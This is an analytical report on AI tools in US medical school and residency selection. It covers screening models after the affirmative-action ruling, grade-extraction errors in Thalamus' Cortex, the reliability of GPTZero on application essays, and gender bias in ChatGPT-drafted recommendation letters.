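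The simplest repair is to delete the three race flags and retrain the model on the same decisions, but those decisions were race-conscious, so the model may reproduce them through proxies such as the socioeconomic indicator. *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School* (Puelz, 2026) provides some evidence of how race may have influenced past admissions decisions. It analysed more than 11,000 applications to Texas Tech's medical school in 2021 and 2022, and found that African American and Hispanic applicants did better than white and Asian applicants with similar grades and test scores. Grades and test scores leave out much of what a committee reads, including essays, so the comparison cannot fully show how much of the gap was due to race.

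Removing the flags can also change which applicants pass the screen. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (2023) describes what happened when sensitive demographic inputs were removed from an undergraduate admissions model. Among the 1,509 highest-ranked of 2,650 applicants, the share from underrepresented minorities fell by 8.3 percentage points and the share of women by 8.5. The share of legacy applicants, typically the children of alumni, did not change. Zucker's model uses a comparable input, the applicant's connection to the institution, and the ruling left such preferences in place.

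A cleaner solution is to train only on decisions made since June 2023. Three admissions cycles have finished since then, which would give Zucker about 15,000 applications. However, if the model was already rejecting applicants in those years, it made many of those decisions itself, and training on them would create the kind of feedback loop Keir and colleagues warn about, in which an algorithm learns from its own predictions.

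There is no public record of whether Zucker retrained its model. AAMCNews reported in January 2025, 18 months after the ruling, that the system received no names, birthplaces or photos, but it did not mention race or retraining. The Zucker paper had already proposed withholding the same kinds of information, so the report is not evidence of a new version. AAMCNews also did not report whether NYU's model had ever used race. In *Equal Opportunity in Medical School Admissions*, the AAMC says that medical schools in general have adapted to the ruling, but applicants to Zucker or NYU have no way to check whether those two schools have.

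The ruling also complicates the proposal that humans review every Native American application, because that would mean handling applications differently by race. The AAMC thinks the ruling is unlikely to affect schools that consider membership of a federally recognised tribe, which the law treats as a political status, but Zucker's flag appears to record racial identity. A school could avoid the issue by having people read every application the model would reject from someone unlike most applicants in its training data, regardless of race.

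Residency programs already faced stricter rules because choosing a resident is an employment decision, and the AAMC notes that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has long prohibited employers from considering race. If the NYU residency model's demographic inputs included race, using them was legally risky well before 2023.

Schools can still check a model's results by race. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a developer who compares the racial effects of several models before choosing one makes no decision about any individual, so the practice differs from what the Court struck down. It concedes that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. The AAMC says the Court associated tracking racial numbers during an admissions cycle with unconstitutional "racial balancing". It is probably safer, then, to test a model on past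 applications before the cycle starts and to audit its results after the cycle ends.

The AAMC's *Guide to Navigating AI Use Cases in Medical Education Selection* (2025) suggests another approach, in which an LLM reads essays and other material for signs of hardship, such as long working hours or a rural home far from a hospital, and shows reviewers the passages it relied on. The LLM would receive no racial data, but essays often reveal race. The Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", so a school would still need to check what the LLM was rewarding.

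### Which schools use these tools in 2026

At least three of the 163 US medical schools have used AI to screen applications. MedEdits' *Which Medical Schools Use AI to Screen Applications?*, a 2026 guide from an admissions consultancy, lists only NYU and Zucker as using AI screening and having published tests of it. GradPilot, which sells essay reviews to applicants, lists the same two. Both omit Geisinger, where Hoover and colleagues said in October 2025 that a machine-learning screening tool and related AI work had saved the admissions committee about 150 hours a year. Other schools may use AI screening without having announced it.

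George Washington University is developing a tool to assess whole applications, and the University of Cincinnati plans to begin with essays. The University of California, San Diego, has only discussed the idea. None of the three had a working system, according to MedEdits.

Commercial products could spread screening models faster than schools' own projects. GradPilot reports that Liaison, a company that runs application services for many health professions, launched a product in March 2026 that calculates a predictive "holistic score" for each applicant. A school that buys such a score needs no data scientists, but its staff may know much less about how the score works.

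AAMCNews reported that Zucker's model cuts 5,000 applications to between 1,500 and 2,000, which the committee then reviews to choose about 800 people to interview. At 20 minutes a file, this saves 1,000 to 1,170 hours a year. Although MedEdits assures applicants that human committees make every interview decision, it also says that the first pass determines whether a faculty member ever opens the file. People at Zucker approve every invitation, but the model's recommendation seems to be final for most of the 3,000 or more applicants who drop out at the first stage.

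### Consistency and the question of who becomes a good doctor

The best argument for these models is that human selection is unreliable. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* (Kreiter, O'Shea and colleagues, 2018) reviewed research on interviews and holistic review. Traditional interviews had an average reliability of about 0.42, where 1 would mean that a second interview with new interviewers and questions ranked applicants identically. More than 150 studies also showed that selection by formula gave better results than human judgement.

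Ioannis Koutroulis, who works in admissions at George Washington University, told AAMCNews that one reviewer may favour research while another prefers community service or is impressed by a Harvard degree. A model gives the same output for the same inputs every time, and because it learns from many reviewers, it may average out their individual preferences. Keir and colleagues hoped for a model that would reflect the committee's shared values without individual prejudices.

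But averaging removes only the errors that differ from reader to reader. A bias that most of the committee shares will pass into the model, as seems to have happened at St George's. Keir and colleagues acknowledge that reducing variability "might in fact have the opposite effect" on systemic bias.

The research on formulas also supports these models less than it seems to. Kreiter and colleagues favour formulas because they predict later performance better than people do. The Zucker and NYU models instead predict what a committee would have decided, and Kreiter and colleagues criticise committee judgement. Such a model could be perfectly consistent and match the faculty's decision in every case without selecting better doctors.

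Other projects have the same weakness. Student Doctor Network's *How AI could change admissions* describes a program that US osteopathic medical colleges discussed in 2021. Using historical data, it correctly predicted interview decisions about 86 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure whether the applicants the program picked did well, which the colleges presumably also want to know, since they train fully licensed physicians.

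Predicting performance directly is hard. Keir and colleagues point out that Zucker enrols about 100 students a year, so five years of data would cover roughly 500 people instead of 22,258. No one knows how rejected applicants would have done there. There is also no agreed measure of a good doctor, and a model trained to find future honours students or specialists in competitive fields might overlook people who would make excellent family doctors. Burk-Rafel said on the Academic Medicine Podcast that nobody yet knew which parts of an application predict success in residency and beyond.

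These obstacles explain why schools fall back on past invitations, but they don't make past invitations a good standard. In its guide, the AAMC warns that an invitation may not reflect an applicant's potential and tells programs to compare interview decisions with how students later perform. In *Evaluating the Influence of MCAT Scores on Medical Student Selection and Performance*, Cherfane, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether MCAT scores improve predictions of performance in medical school beyond grades and interviews.

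Burk-Rafel suggested a more practical improvement. He advised against training AI on "broken processes" and proposed having reviewers give a smaller set of applications a full holistic reading, then training the model on those decisions alone. The model would still imitate human judgement, but it would learn from careful decisions.

Schools could also check for applicants their models wrongly reject. Zucker's committee, for example, could read a random 200 of the files its model had rejected, mixed with others so that readers did not know which were which. That would take about 67 hours, a small part of the time the model saves. If the error rate in the 2020–2021 trial still held, the readers would find about eight people they wanted to interview.

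## Wrong grades in the Cortex residency review tool

Cortex, the Thalamus tool that extracts residency applicants' clerkship grades, has a simpler task than the screening models at Zucker and NYU because it does not predict who should get an interview. It makes an error when the grade it shows differs from the one on the transcript. These errors were hard to count in autumn 2025. Some programs noticed wrong grades, but applicants could not see what Cortex was showing about them.

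### From transcript to percentile

Medical schools use more than 40 grading scales, including letters, numbers and categories such as honours, high pass and pass. They also differ in how often they give the top grade. According to Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025), the average school awards honours in a core clerkship to 30 to 40 percent of students, but the share ranges from 5 to 99.9 percent. A program director may therefore learn much more from an honours grade at one school than at another.

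Comparing applicants became harder in 2022, when Step 1 of the US medical licensing examination stopped giving numerical scores. Reviewers also have little time. Sumner, Howell and colleagues report in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Residency Application Evaluation* that programs reject 30 to 65 percent of applications, depending on the specialty, before any holistic review. The AAMC told programs that Cortex reduces screening time by an average of 50 percent.

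According to Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025), the tool first turns each transcript into plain text, extracting it directly from files with readable text and using an LLM to transcribe scanned images. An LLM then picks out the courses and grades and matches them to seven core clerkships: internal medicine, surgery, obstetrics and gynaecology, paediatrics, neurology, psychiatry and family medicine. If the tool cannot read a grade reliably, reviewers are meant to see a "View Transcript" link instead.

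Cortex then calculates a percentile for each grade by adding the share of classmates with a lower grade to half the share with the same grade. If a school gives 35 percent of its students honours, 45 percent high pass and 20 percent pass, honours is at the 82.5th percentile (65 + 17.5), high pass at the 42.5th and pass at the 10th. Honours would be at the 97.5th percentile at a school that gives it to only 5 percent of students, but at about the 50th where nearly everyone gets it.

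The calculation magnifies reading errors. At the invented school, a student whose honours grade Cortex misread as a pass would drop from the 82.5th percentile to the 10th. At a school where all 100 students passed, everyone should be at the 50th percentile, but a student whose pass was misread as a fail would appear at the 0.5th.

Even a correct percentile is easy to misunderstand. Thalamus describes it as the percentage of students who received the same grade or lower, but Cortex calculates something different. In the company's example, 80 percent of a class passes and 20 percent fails, and Cortex puts a pass at the 60th percentile. Everyone in that class received a pass or lower, so the written definition would give 100. The comparison also includes only classmates who applied through ERAS and, where possible, took the clerkship in the same term, so two students with the same grade can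 have different percentiles.

### The reports and the company's response

Thalamus and the AAMC began working together in April 2023 and piloted Cortex in orthopaedic surgery, urology, and physical medicine and rehabilitation in the 2024–2025 season. Programs originally paid for Cortex, but the AAMC then announced that every program in ERAS would get it free from July 2025. Programs gained access automatically when they registered for ERAS, and the AAMC said they could use Cortex alongside or instead of its own application software.

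Programs could start reviewing applications on September 24, 2025, and reports of wrong grades followed within days. In Thalamus' *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), published on October 6, chief executive Jason Reminick acknowledged "a small number of reports" of inaccurate grades and said the company had corrected each confirmed error immediately. He stressed that programs could not filter, sort or automatically reject applicants using the extracted grades, and that the original transcripts remained correct and visible in Cortex. He advised applicants not to contact programs about their transcripts.

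On the programmers' forum Hacker News, an anonymous applicant posting as medicalthrow wrote in *GPT-5o-mini hallucinates medical residency applicant grades* that some programs had found discrepancies and that the errors were often false fails. Applicants couldn't see the extracted grades, so this account was probably second-hand.

Thalamus held a webinar for 190 medical school representatives on October 14 and published a longer statement two days later. The company said it had received 10 reports of inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer inquiries that season, and that Cortex was now more than 99.3 percent accurate. About 10 percent of residency programs had so far used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants. Thalamus said there was no current evidence that the errors had affected anyone's chance of an interview.

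The first figure, 10 out of 4,000 inquiries, is not an error rate, because the inquiries were customers' questions of all kinds. The 10 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because applicants typically apply to many programs. If programs used Cortex at random, an applicant to 30 programs would have about a 96 percent chance of applying to at least one that used it (1 − 0.9³⁰). Use may have been concentrated in certain specialties, such as the three in the pilot, which would make exposure more likely for some applicants and less likely for others. The 10 percent figure also covered only the first three weeks of the season. By May 2026, Thalamus was telling reporters that about 1,500 residency programs used the tool, according to Futurism.

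### Text recognition or hallucination

Thalamus attributed the wrong grades to text-recognition errors in poor-quality or misaligned documents and denied that "AI hallucination" was the cause. An LLM hallucinates when it produces output its source does not support. The denial is hard to reconcile with the method the company had published 17 days earlier, which used an LLM to recognize the text in scanned transcripts.

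Thalamus had only recently switched to an LLM. *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2024), published by Thalamus, describes an earlier version that read scans with Tesseract, a conventional text-recognition program. Thalamus said that the LLM was significantly more accurate because it could use context to interpret abbreviations, medical terms and unusual layouts. But a model that uses context to work out a faint course title can also supply a plausible grade where the real one is illegible.

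In its warning about hallucinations, Thalamus told programs that its system might "misinterpret, over-generalize, or fabricate structure from ambiguous transcript data". A grade misread from a blurred scan fits that description, even if the scan was the original cause of the error.

The reported false fails do not show which step caused them, because a conventional program or an LLM could easily mistake a P for an F. To find the cause of each wrong grade, Thalamus would need to compare the transcript, the text that the first step produced and the grade that Cortex displayed. If the text was already wrong, the fault lay in the reading step; otherwise, the LLM that sorted the grades made the mistake. Thalamus has not published such a comparison.

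Thalamus used LLMs for the repair too, running the affected transcripts through three OpenAI models and comparing the results. It also began extracting grades from the Medical Student Performance Evaluation (MSPE), the medical school's summary of each student's record, and displayed whichever source gave the more accurate result. The MSPE is probably the better check because it is a separate document, whereas models from the same developer may well misread a bad scan in the same way.

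Two errors in the company's accounts made the tool harder to assess. The 2025 methodology names one of its models as "GPT-5o-mini", which, as medicalthrow pointed out, does not exist. Thalamus probably meant GPT-5-mini, one of the three models in the repair. The October statements also date the grade tool to 2020, although Thalamus had written in September that it presented a proof of concept in November 2023 and launched the tool in September 2024. The earlier date may refer to Cortex as a whole. The company said that accuracy was consistent with previous years, but the LLM-based tool had been through only one earlier season, as a beta release.

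### How many applicants the errors could affect

The 99.3 percent figure describes Cortex after the repairs. Thalamus did not publish the accuracy of the grades that programs saw in the first weeks, but it must have been lower, since the company said the repairs had increased accuracy to that level. Thalamus also defined several measures, including precision and recall, without saying which one the figure referred to.

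Even so, the figure gives a rough idea of how many applicants could be affected. If 0.7 percent of displayed grades are wrong and an applicant has seven, the chance that all seven are right is 0.993⁷, or about 95.2 percent, so about 4.8 percent of applicants would have at least one wrong grade. Among 10,000 applicants, that is about 480 people, far more than the 10 reports.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong grade doesn't make another more likely. That is unlikely to be true in Cortex. A blurred or crooked scan can cause errors throughout a transcript, and if the software misreads a school's grading scale, the grades of everyone at that school can be affected. Some schools also give one grade for several clerkships, such as neurology, psychiatry and family medicine. Cortex copies that grade to each clerkship, so if it misreads the grade, all of those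 entries are wrong.

The table shows three ways in which 490 wrong grades, 0.7 percent of the total, could fall among the 10,000 applicants.

| Pattern of errors | Applicants with a wrong grade | Average wrong grades for each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 480 | 1 |
| All seven grades wrong on each affected transcript | 70 | 7 |
| All errors at two schools with 100 applicants each | about 190 | 2.6 |

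In the last case, 35 percent of the grades at the two schools are wrong, and about 95 percent of their applicants have at least one error, while applicants from other schools have none. Clustering reduces the number of people affected but harms each of them much more. It also distorts the percentiles of classmates whose grades are correct, because Cortex calculates them from the whole group.

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show this pattern. Thalamus said it measured precision and recall separately for each medical school. It could therefore publish the results by school, or at least tell each school its own. Deans could then warn their students and check the worst-affected transcripts themselves.

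International graduates face a different risk because their transcripts are more often handwritten, badly copied or in need of translation, and Thalamus acknowledged that its coverage of their schools was limited. Withholding a doubtful grade is safer than displaying a wrong one, but the reviewer then has to open the transcript, and a busy reviewer may prefer an applicant whose grades are already on screen.

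The tool may still make fewer mistakes than people do. A developer who had processed more than 10 million shipping documents wrote on Hacker News that people were about 65 percent accurate at extracting the data, compared with 92 percent for the best LLM tested. The comment is anonymous and transcripts are a different task, but reviewers who interpret dozens of grading scales by hand surely make errors too. Their errors tend to differ between programs, whereas a wrong grade in Cortex can appear at every program that uses the tool and receives the application.

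### Whether reviewers would notice

Thalamus defended Cortex mainly by arguing that people stayed in control. The ban on filtering by extracted grades does protect applicants, because a false fail could not remove someone from the list before anyone had seen the application. A low test score can do that when a program sets a minimum. Programs could also hide the extracted grades.

Access to the original documents offers weaker protection. A reviewer can correct a wrong grade only by opening the transcript or MSPE and noticing that it differs. Thalamus encouraged reviewers to check everything against the official transcript and displayed a reminder to do so. But a reviewer who checks all seven grades saves no time on grades, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use the tool. In 2024, Thalamus listed "analysis of grades without manual review of a transcript and/or MSPE" as a key feature.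 In the 2025 version, it dropped that phrase and promised to reduce the burden of manual review.

Thalamus argued that reviewers need to open these documents anyway to see results that Cortex does not extract, such as those from sub-internships, which are advanced hospital placements. It based this on more than six years of research into how programs used the software. Some reviewers surely open them for applicants they are seriously considering. Reviewers are less likely to open them for an applicant who seems weak because the summary page shows a fail, though that applicant most needs the grade checked.

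Thalamus also said that faculty had identified the correct grade in every reported case. This is almost true by definition, because a program would hardly report a wrong grade it hadn't noticed. The statement would be true even if reviewers had missed many other errors. The company found some errors through its own checks too, and said that faculty identified those grades correctly when they looked at the original transcripts, but this doesn't show how often faculty look at them.

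Thalamus could have tested the defence directly by giving experienced reviewers invented applications, some with a wrong grade, and counting how many of the errors they caught. Many programs schedule interviews through another Thalamus product, so the company may also be able to check whether applicants with wrong grades received fewer invitations than similar applicants with correct ones. Without such a comparison, the lack of evidence of harm is weak evidence that no applicants were harmed.

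Sumner and colleagues searched for studies of AI in residency selection published up to September 2023 and found only 12. Nine predicted outcomes such as interview invitations or a program's ranking of applicants, and three analysed recommendation letters. None tested whether software reads grades correctly or whether reviewers notice when it doesn't.

### What applicants could see and do

Applicants are the most likely to spot a wrong grade, because they know all seven of their grades and have every reason to check them. In the 2025–2026 season, Cortex showed the extracted grades to programs but not to applicants. Programs could report errors through the software, while applicants could only write to customer support.

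Thalamus said it had not emailed every applicant because it did not want to "create unnecessary panic or confusion". Few people had reported errors, and the programs it contacted had relied on the original documents. The company later acknowledged that many students wanted to know more about how Cortex displayed their data, and apologised to those who thought a wider announcement would have helped.

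Thalamus could have written only to applicants whose displayed grades it had corrected, since an email to everyone might well have alarmed thousands of people whose grades were correct. It could have told each affected applicant which grade was wrong, when it was visible and, if it recorded this, which programs had opened the application. Correcting the displayed grade does not help an applicant whom a program has already turned down. With these details, applicants could have asked the programs to look again.

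On Hacker News, one commenter suggested that applicants enter their own grades in a form. Medicalthrow replied that this would be very difficult because schools grade so differently and students may not see everything in their MSPE. Checking grades is much easier than entering them, and another commenter proposed that the LLM fill them in for the applicant to review, as many job sites do with details extracted from a résumé. A program could still verify any disputed grade against the transcript, so applicants would have little chance to improve their own records.

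In October 2025, Thalamus similarly promised to build a portal where applicants and medical schools could see and confirm the extracted grades, in time for the season beginning in July 2026. It also planned an AI advisory board of students, medical schools and residency programs. It proposed that schools send grades directly as data, which would remove the need to read transcripts.

It is unclear whether the portal or the board existed when the 2026–2027 season began. In April 2026, Thalamus announced a partnership with Trustible on AI governance, and in July it advertised a "more intuitive experience for applicants". Neither announcement shows that applicants can check their grades. On its public AI page in June 2026, Thalamus listed grade normalization in Cortex among the things its AI does, but also wrote that Cortex had no AI features in use. It may have switched the tool off between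 seasons, or one of the entries may have been out of date.

### An applicant's search for an explanation

The uncertainty extended beyond grades. In May 2026, Futurism summarised a WIRED investigation into the case of Chad Markey, a student at an Ivy League medical school who applied to 82 residency programs in the 2025–2026 season. He had good grades and at least 10 published papers. He had also taken three medically necessary leaves of absence for an autoimmune disease, but his record classed them as "voluntary". After a run of rejections, he suspected that Cortex had counted the leaves against him and spent months trying to find out.

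Futurism reports that Markey tried to reverse-engineer the tool and found compelling evidence that it gave lower scores to applications with "voluntary" leaves. That conclusion is doubtful, because Thalamus denied that Cortex had scored or ranked any applicants that season, and an imitation built from outside cannot show what the real software did with his application. Markey also emailed residency administrators and received 10 offers, presumably of interviews, since the Match fills the posts. This suggests that some programs had overlooked a strong candidate, but busy people using ordinary filters could have overlooked him without AI.

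Markey's difficulty in getting an answer is better evidence of a problem. Only five of the 82 programs confirmed to WIRED that they were not using Cortex. He could not know whether the other 77 had used it to review his application, let alone whether it had displayed his record correctly.

Concerns about Cortex appeared in a medical journal as well as in anonymous applicants' posts online. Futurism cites an editorial in *Laryngoscope* that described "persistent errors" in the tool with the potential to harm both applicants and programs.

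### The AAMC's two roles

The AAMC helped create the grade tool as well as distribute it. Thalamus wrote in 2024 that it had developed the tool "in collaboration with AAMC", with an innovation grant that came out of their partnership. The 2025 version of the document no longer credits the AAMC with helping to develop the tool.

At the same time, the AAMC was writing principles for the responsible use of AI in choosing medical students and residents. In February 2024, ten months after the partnership began, the AAMC convened a committee of seven experts in data science, organisational psychology and residency selection. According to the AAMC, the committee met several times over six months and reviewed standards from other industries. When the AAMC announced free access to Cortex that November, it told programs that the software "aligns with" these principles.

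The two roles can support each other. An organisation that distributes a tool can insist on conditions that an outside critic could only recommend, and the AAMC had good reason to want a fairer way of comparing grades. But the AAMC was also vouching for a product it had helped to develop, and its announcement mentioned no independent test. The AAMC's members include the medical schools whose students were applying and the teaching hospitals choosing among them. A program that received Cortex automatically through ERAS could reasonably assume that someone other than the vendor had checked it.

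Thalamus said that after the tool became free, many new users skipped the full training that used to come with a purchase, and that some misunderstood the percentiles as a result. The AAMC had planned a practice version with invented applicants for June 2025, but did not require training before programs could use the tool.

The AAMC does not appear to have published its own response to the errors. Thalamus said it worked with the association, medical schools and program leaders to pass on verified information. In November 2025, a month after the second statement, Ioannis Koutroulis of George Washington University spoke on the AAMC's behalf about AI in resident selection at a meeting of university ear, nose and throat surgeons. *AI Transforms Otolaryngology* (Ahmed, Krane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the speakers presented such tools as support for human judgement. Koutroulis shared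 the session with a co-founder of Medicratic, whose AI platform later became part of Thalamus.

A year later, the AAMC still described Cortex as using optical character recognition to extract grades, without mentioning LLMs or the 2025 errors. An applicant who relied on that description would not know that an LLM had processed their transcript, or that they had any reason to ask about the grades it extracted.

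## Detecting AI-written essays and examination cheating

Medical schools also have to decide how much AI applicants may use, and what to do when they suspect an applicant has used too much. The American Medical College Application Service (AMCAS), the AAMC's central application system, banned AI-written personal essays for the 2023–2024 cycle, the first to open after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AAMC's *2024 AMCAS Application Workbook* (2023) told applicants that their essay must not be "the work of another author or the product of artificial intelligence".

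The ban lasted one application cycle. AAMC's *Certification Statements* now allow applicants to use mentors, peers, advisers or AI tools "for brainstorming, proofreading, or editing", as long as the result truly reflects their own work and experiences. Pantor and Wimsatt's *Supporting Applicants through the 2027 AMCAS Application Cycle* lists no change to this statement for the cycle that opened in May 2026.

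The line between editing and writing is unclear, and application services draw it differently. GradPilot's *Medical School AI Policies* reports that the Texas application service allows AI for brainstorming and editing but prohibits it in interviews. According to a GradPilot comparison, the service for physician assistant programs permits AI to correct grammar but not to rephrase. An applicant who asks a chatbot to rephrase a sentence may therefore break one service's rules while following another's.

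Chuck's October 2026 article on the latest applicant survey discusses this need for clear guidance, along with trust, authenticity and equity. The Health Professional Student Association, which ran that survey, found in an earlier one that most applicants were comfortable using generative AI, while many others took the application services' bans seriously. If nobody can enforce these bans, they mainly disadvantage the applicants who obey them.

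### How GPTZero scores an essay

In *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, Spies, Ratts and Hagemann (2026) ran 6,000 essays through GPTZero, a commercial detector, to estimate how many applicants had used AI despite the ban. They describe a detection method based on two features of a text, perplexity and burstiness.

Perplexity measures how hard a text's words are to predict. A language model assigns each word a probability based on the words before it. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. Replacing the last word with a surprising one, with a probability of 0.01, raises it to about 6.3.

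Burstiness is the variation in sentence length and structure. People tend to write with higher perplexity and burstiness than LLMs do, so predictable prose with uniform sentences looks like AI output. Both measures are only proxies for who wrote the text, and an applicant's own essay could look AI-written if it explains a wish to help patients in conventional phrases.

GPTZero estimates the probabilities that a person wrote the whole text, that AI wrote all of it, and that it is a mixture. For one essay written entirely by a person, these were 0.945, 0.054 and 0.001. Spies and colleagues used the first probability, called the human score here, which is not the share of sentences a person wrote. Essays scoring below 0.5 are described here as flagged because, by GPTZero's estimate, AI probably wrote at least part of them.

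The researchers first tested the detector on essays of known origin. Five human-written essays from their own files had a median human score of 0.93. The 104 AI-generated essays, half from GPT-3.5 and half from Claude 3 Sonnet, had a median of 0.01.

This was an easy test because it included no AI drafts that a person had reworked and no human drafts that AI had polished, which applicants are more likely to submit. Five human essays are also too few to measure the false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 2.7 percent of human essays would still have an 87 percent chance of correctly classifying all five (0.973⁵).

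### Essays from before and after ChatGPT

The better control was a set of real applications from before ChatGPT. The 6,000 essays came from 2,364 applicants to one US medical school in the 2021–2022 and 2023–2024 cycles. For each cycle, the team took 1,000 personal essays from the AMCAS form and 1,000 answers to each of the school's own two questions, one about a time the applicant had been unsuccessful and one inviting any further information.

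GPTZero flagged 2.7 percent of the personal essays from 2021–2022 and 12.3 percent of those from 2023–2024. The median human score fell from 0.83 to 0.77. Spies and colleagues treat the 2.7 percent as mostly false positives because applicants in the first group had little or no access to generative AI. That group's median was below 0.89, the lowest score among the five human controls, so these essays, which the researchers wrote themselves, were not typical of what applicants write.

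The two rates make it possible to estimate how many of the later flags were wrong. Suppose that GPTZero still flagged 2.7 percent of essays written without AI and caught every essay written with it. If *a* is the share written with AI, then *a* + 0.027(1 − *a*) = 0.123, which gives *a* = 0.099. In 1,000 essays:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written with AI | 99 | 0 | 99 |
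| Written without AI | 24 | 877 | 901 |
| Total | 123 | 877 | 1,000 |

About 24 of the 123 flags, or a fifth, would be false. This fraction hardly depends on the assumption that GPTZero caught every AI essay. If it caught only 65 percent, as in a small test that Spies and colleagues cite, 19 percent of its flags would be false. In that case, about 154 applicants would have used AI and GPTZero would have missed 54 of them, so the study's estimate that about 10 percent of essays had help from AI could be too low.

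The fraction of flags that are wrong depends on how many applicants use AI. If only 2 percent did, GPTZero would flag 20 of them and about 26 honest applicants, so most of its flags would be wrong. In 2021–2022, almost all of its flags were wrong.

AMCAS had 49,570 applicants in 2023–2024. If the same rates held for all of them, about 1,200 would have had their personal essays falsely flagged. As with a wrong grade in Cortex, the same false flag could appear at every school that received the essay and used the detector.

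False-positive rates also vary widely between tests. GPTZero's was 10 percent in the small test and less than 1 percent in a larger one. *Can Residency Programs Detect Artificial Intelligence Use in Personal Statements?* tested three detectors on residency essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero rated them 11 to 36 percent likely to be AI-made, while Winston AI rated all of them fully human. *Reimagining pharmacology education* reports that OpenAI withdrew its detector within six months. The detector had caught 26 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text.

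Because AMCAS now allows applicants to edit with AI, even a correct flag is not evidence that someone broke the rules. A detector would have to distinguish essays that AI edited from essays that AI drafted, and the study did not test whether GPTZero can do this.

### Applicants who need visas

In the 2023–2024 essays, applicants who needed a visa had human scores about nine percentage points lower than US citizens, after Spies and colleagues adjusted for age, grades and other differences. Among applicants with all three essays in the sample, the gap was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

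These applicants may have used AI more, perhaps to correct their English, or the detector may have mistaken a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences for AI writing. The 2021–2022 essays could help separate the two explanations, because ChatGPT could hardly have caused a similar gap in that cycle, but the team analyzed visa status only for the later cycle.

AI detectors can be unreliable, especially for non-native English speakers. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, reports on six experiments in which detectors wrongly flagged a median of 55.7 percent of texts by non-native English speakers, compared with 3.2 percent for native speakers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 non-native speakers use AI and a detector with that error rate flags them all. It would also flag about 501 of the other 900, so about five out of six flags would be false.

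GPTZero did better here. About 7 percent of the 2021–2022 applicants were not US citizens, so they would have written roughly 71 of the 1,000 personal essays. Even if all 27 flags had been on their essays, the false-positive rate for this group would have been 38 percent. But visa status is a crude measure of whether someone is a native English speaker. A Canadian who needs a visa may have spoken English from birth, and a US citizen may have learned it as a teenager.

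### Whether AI help gave an advantage

The school used essays at every stage of selection, yet Spies and colleagues found no significant link between an applicant's human score and an invitation to interview or an offer of a place. They concluded that AI use gave no apparent advantage.

The evidence is stronger for interviews than for offers. Applicants whose essays had a human score of 1 had 1.61 times the odds of an interview compared with those whose essays scored 0 (95 percent confidence interval 0.87 to 3.02). At the lower end of that interval, applicants with AI-like essays would have about 15 percent better odds, so a large advantage for them is unlikely, but a substantial disadvantage is possible. For offers, the interval was 0.46 to 2.96, so applicants with AI-like essays could have more than twice the odds. Only 79 people in this analysis received an offer.

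Readers may not notice that an essay was written by AI. *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements* found no significant difference between the two kinds of essay in readability, originality or persuasiveness. It also describes a study in which 30 members of an emergency medicine residency directors' council rated five AI essays and five human-written ones about equally. Spies and colleagues discuss another comparison, in which readers could not tell AI essays from human ones and gave the AI essays slightly higher marks.

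Human oversight of AI detectors is limited because a reviewer cannot reliably tell from reading a flagged essay whether the flag is correct, and the flag itself may well influence the reviewer's judgement.

Spies and colleagues advise schools not to use detectors on individual applicants, but to study the scores only in aggregate so that they can rewrite questions that seem to attract AI answers. Scores were lower for the school's own two questions than for the personal essay, which they think may reflect the pressure of answering many such questions quickly. They suggest that schools reconsider whether they need the extra essays. Thalamus also does not check whether residency essays were written with AI, and the AAMC explains that this avoids biases that disproportionately affect some applicants.

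### Coaching and authenticity

The argument for allowing AI in application essays is that applicants already get help. Many have parents or advisers who read their drafts, and some pay for professional editing. A chatbot could give similar help to applicants who have neither. The argument against it is that schools read essays to learn about an applicant's motives and experiences and the quality of work to expect, and they learn less about these from an essay that AI wrote.

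The second argument applies equally to an essay rewritten by a paid consultant, so it does not justify treating AI as uniquely dishonest. The first argument has less evidence than one might expect. Spies and colleagues compared applicants from less advantaged families, where neither parent had a degree or a professional or managerial job, with all other applicants and found no significant difference in human scores. There was therefore no sign that less advantaged applicants used AI more, although it may still have helped them more.

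Detectors could make the inequality worse. Text from newer chatbots is harder to detect, and wealthier applicants can pay for better versions. They can also hire a person, whose work detectors are not designed to find. The current AMCAS rule is fairer in this respect because it treats mentors and AI tools alike, though it relies on applicants' honesty.

### Recommendation letters drafted by ChatGPT

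Referees may use AI more freely than applicants, but the AAMC warns them that AI drafts may describe applicants differently depending on their backgrounds, for example by calling some leaders and others warm and helpful.

In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) tested for gender bias in letters for applicants to orthopaedic surgery, where women make up about 20 percent of residents. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts describing a referee's relationship with an applicant. The prompts in each pair were identical except that one was about "Hannah" and the other about "Eric", with matching pronouns. ChatGPT-5.0 wrote a letter for each prompt, and software measured the share of words in categories such as achievement, leadership and warmth. The team then repeated the experiment, naming every applicant "Alex" and changing only the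 pronouns.

The letters were about the same length and equally positive. They did not differ significantly in words associated with leadership or warmth, where the team had most reason to fear stereotyping. Letters for Hannah contained more auxiliary verbs (such as "can"), personal pronouns and words about communication. In the second experiment, those differences disappeared, but letters for a female Alex contained more "prosocial" words, such as "dependable" and "loyal".

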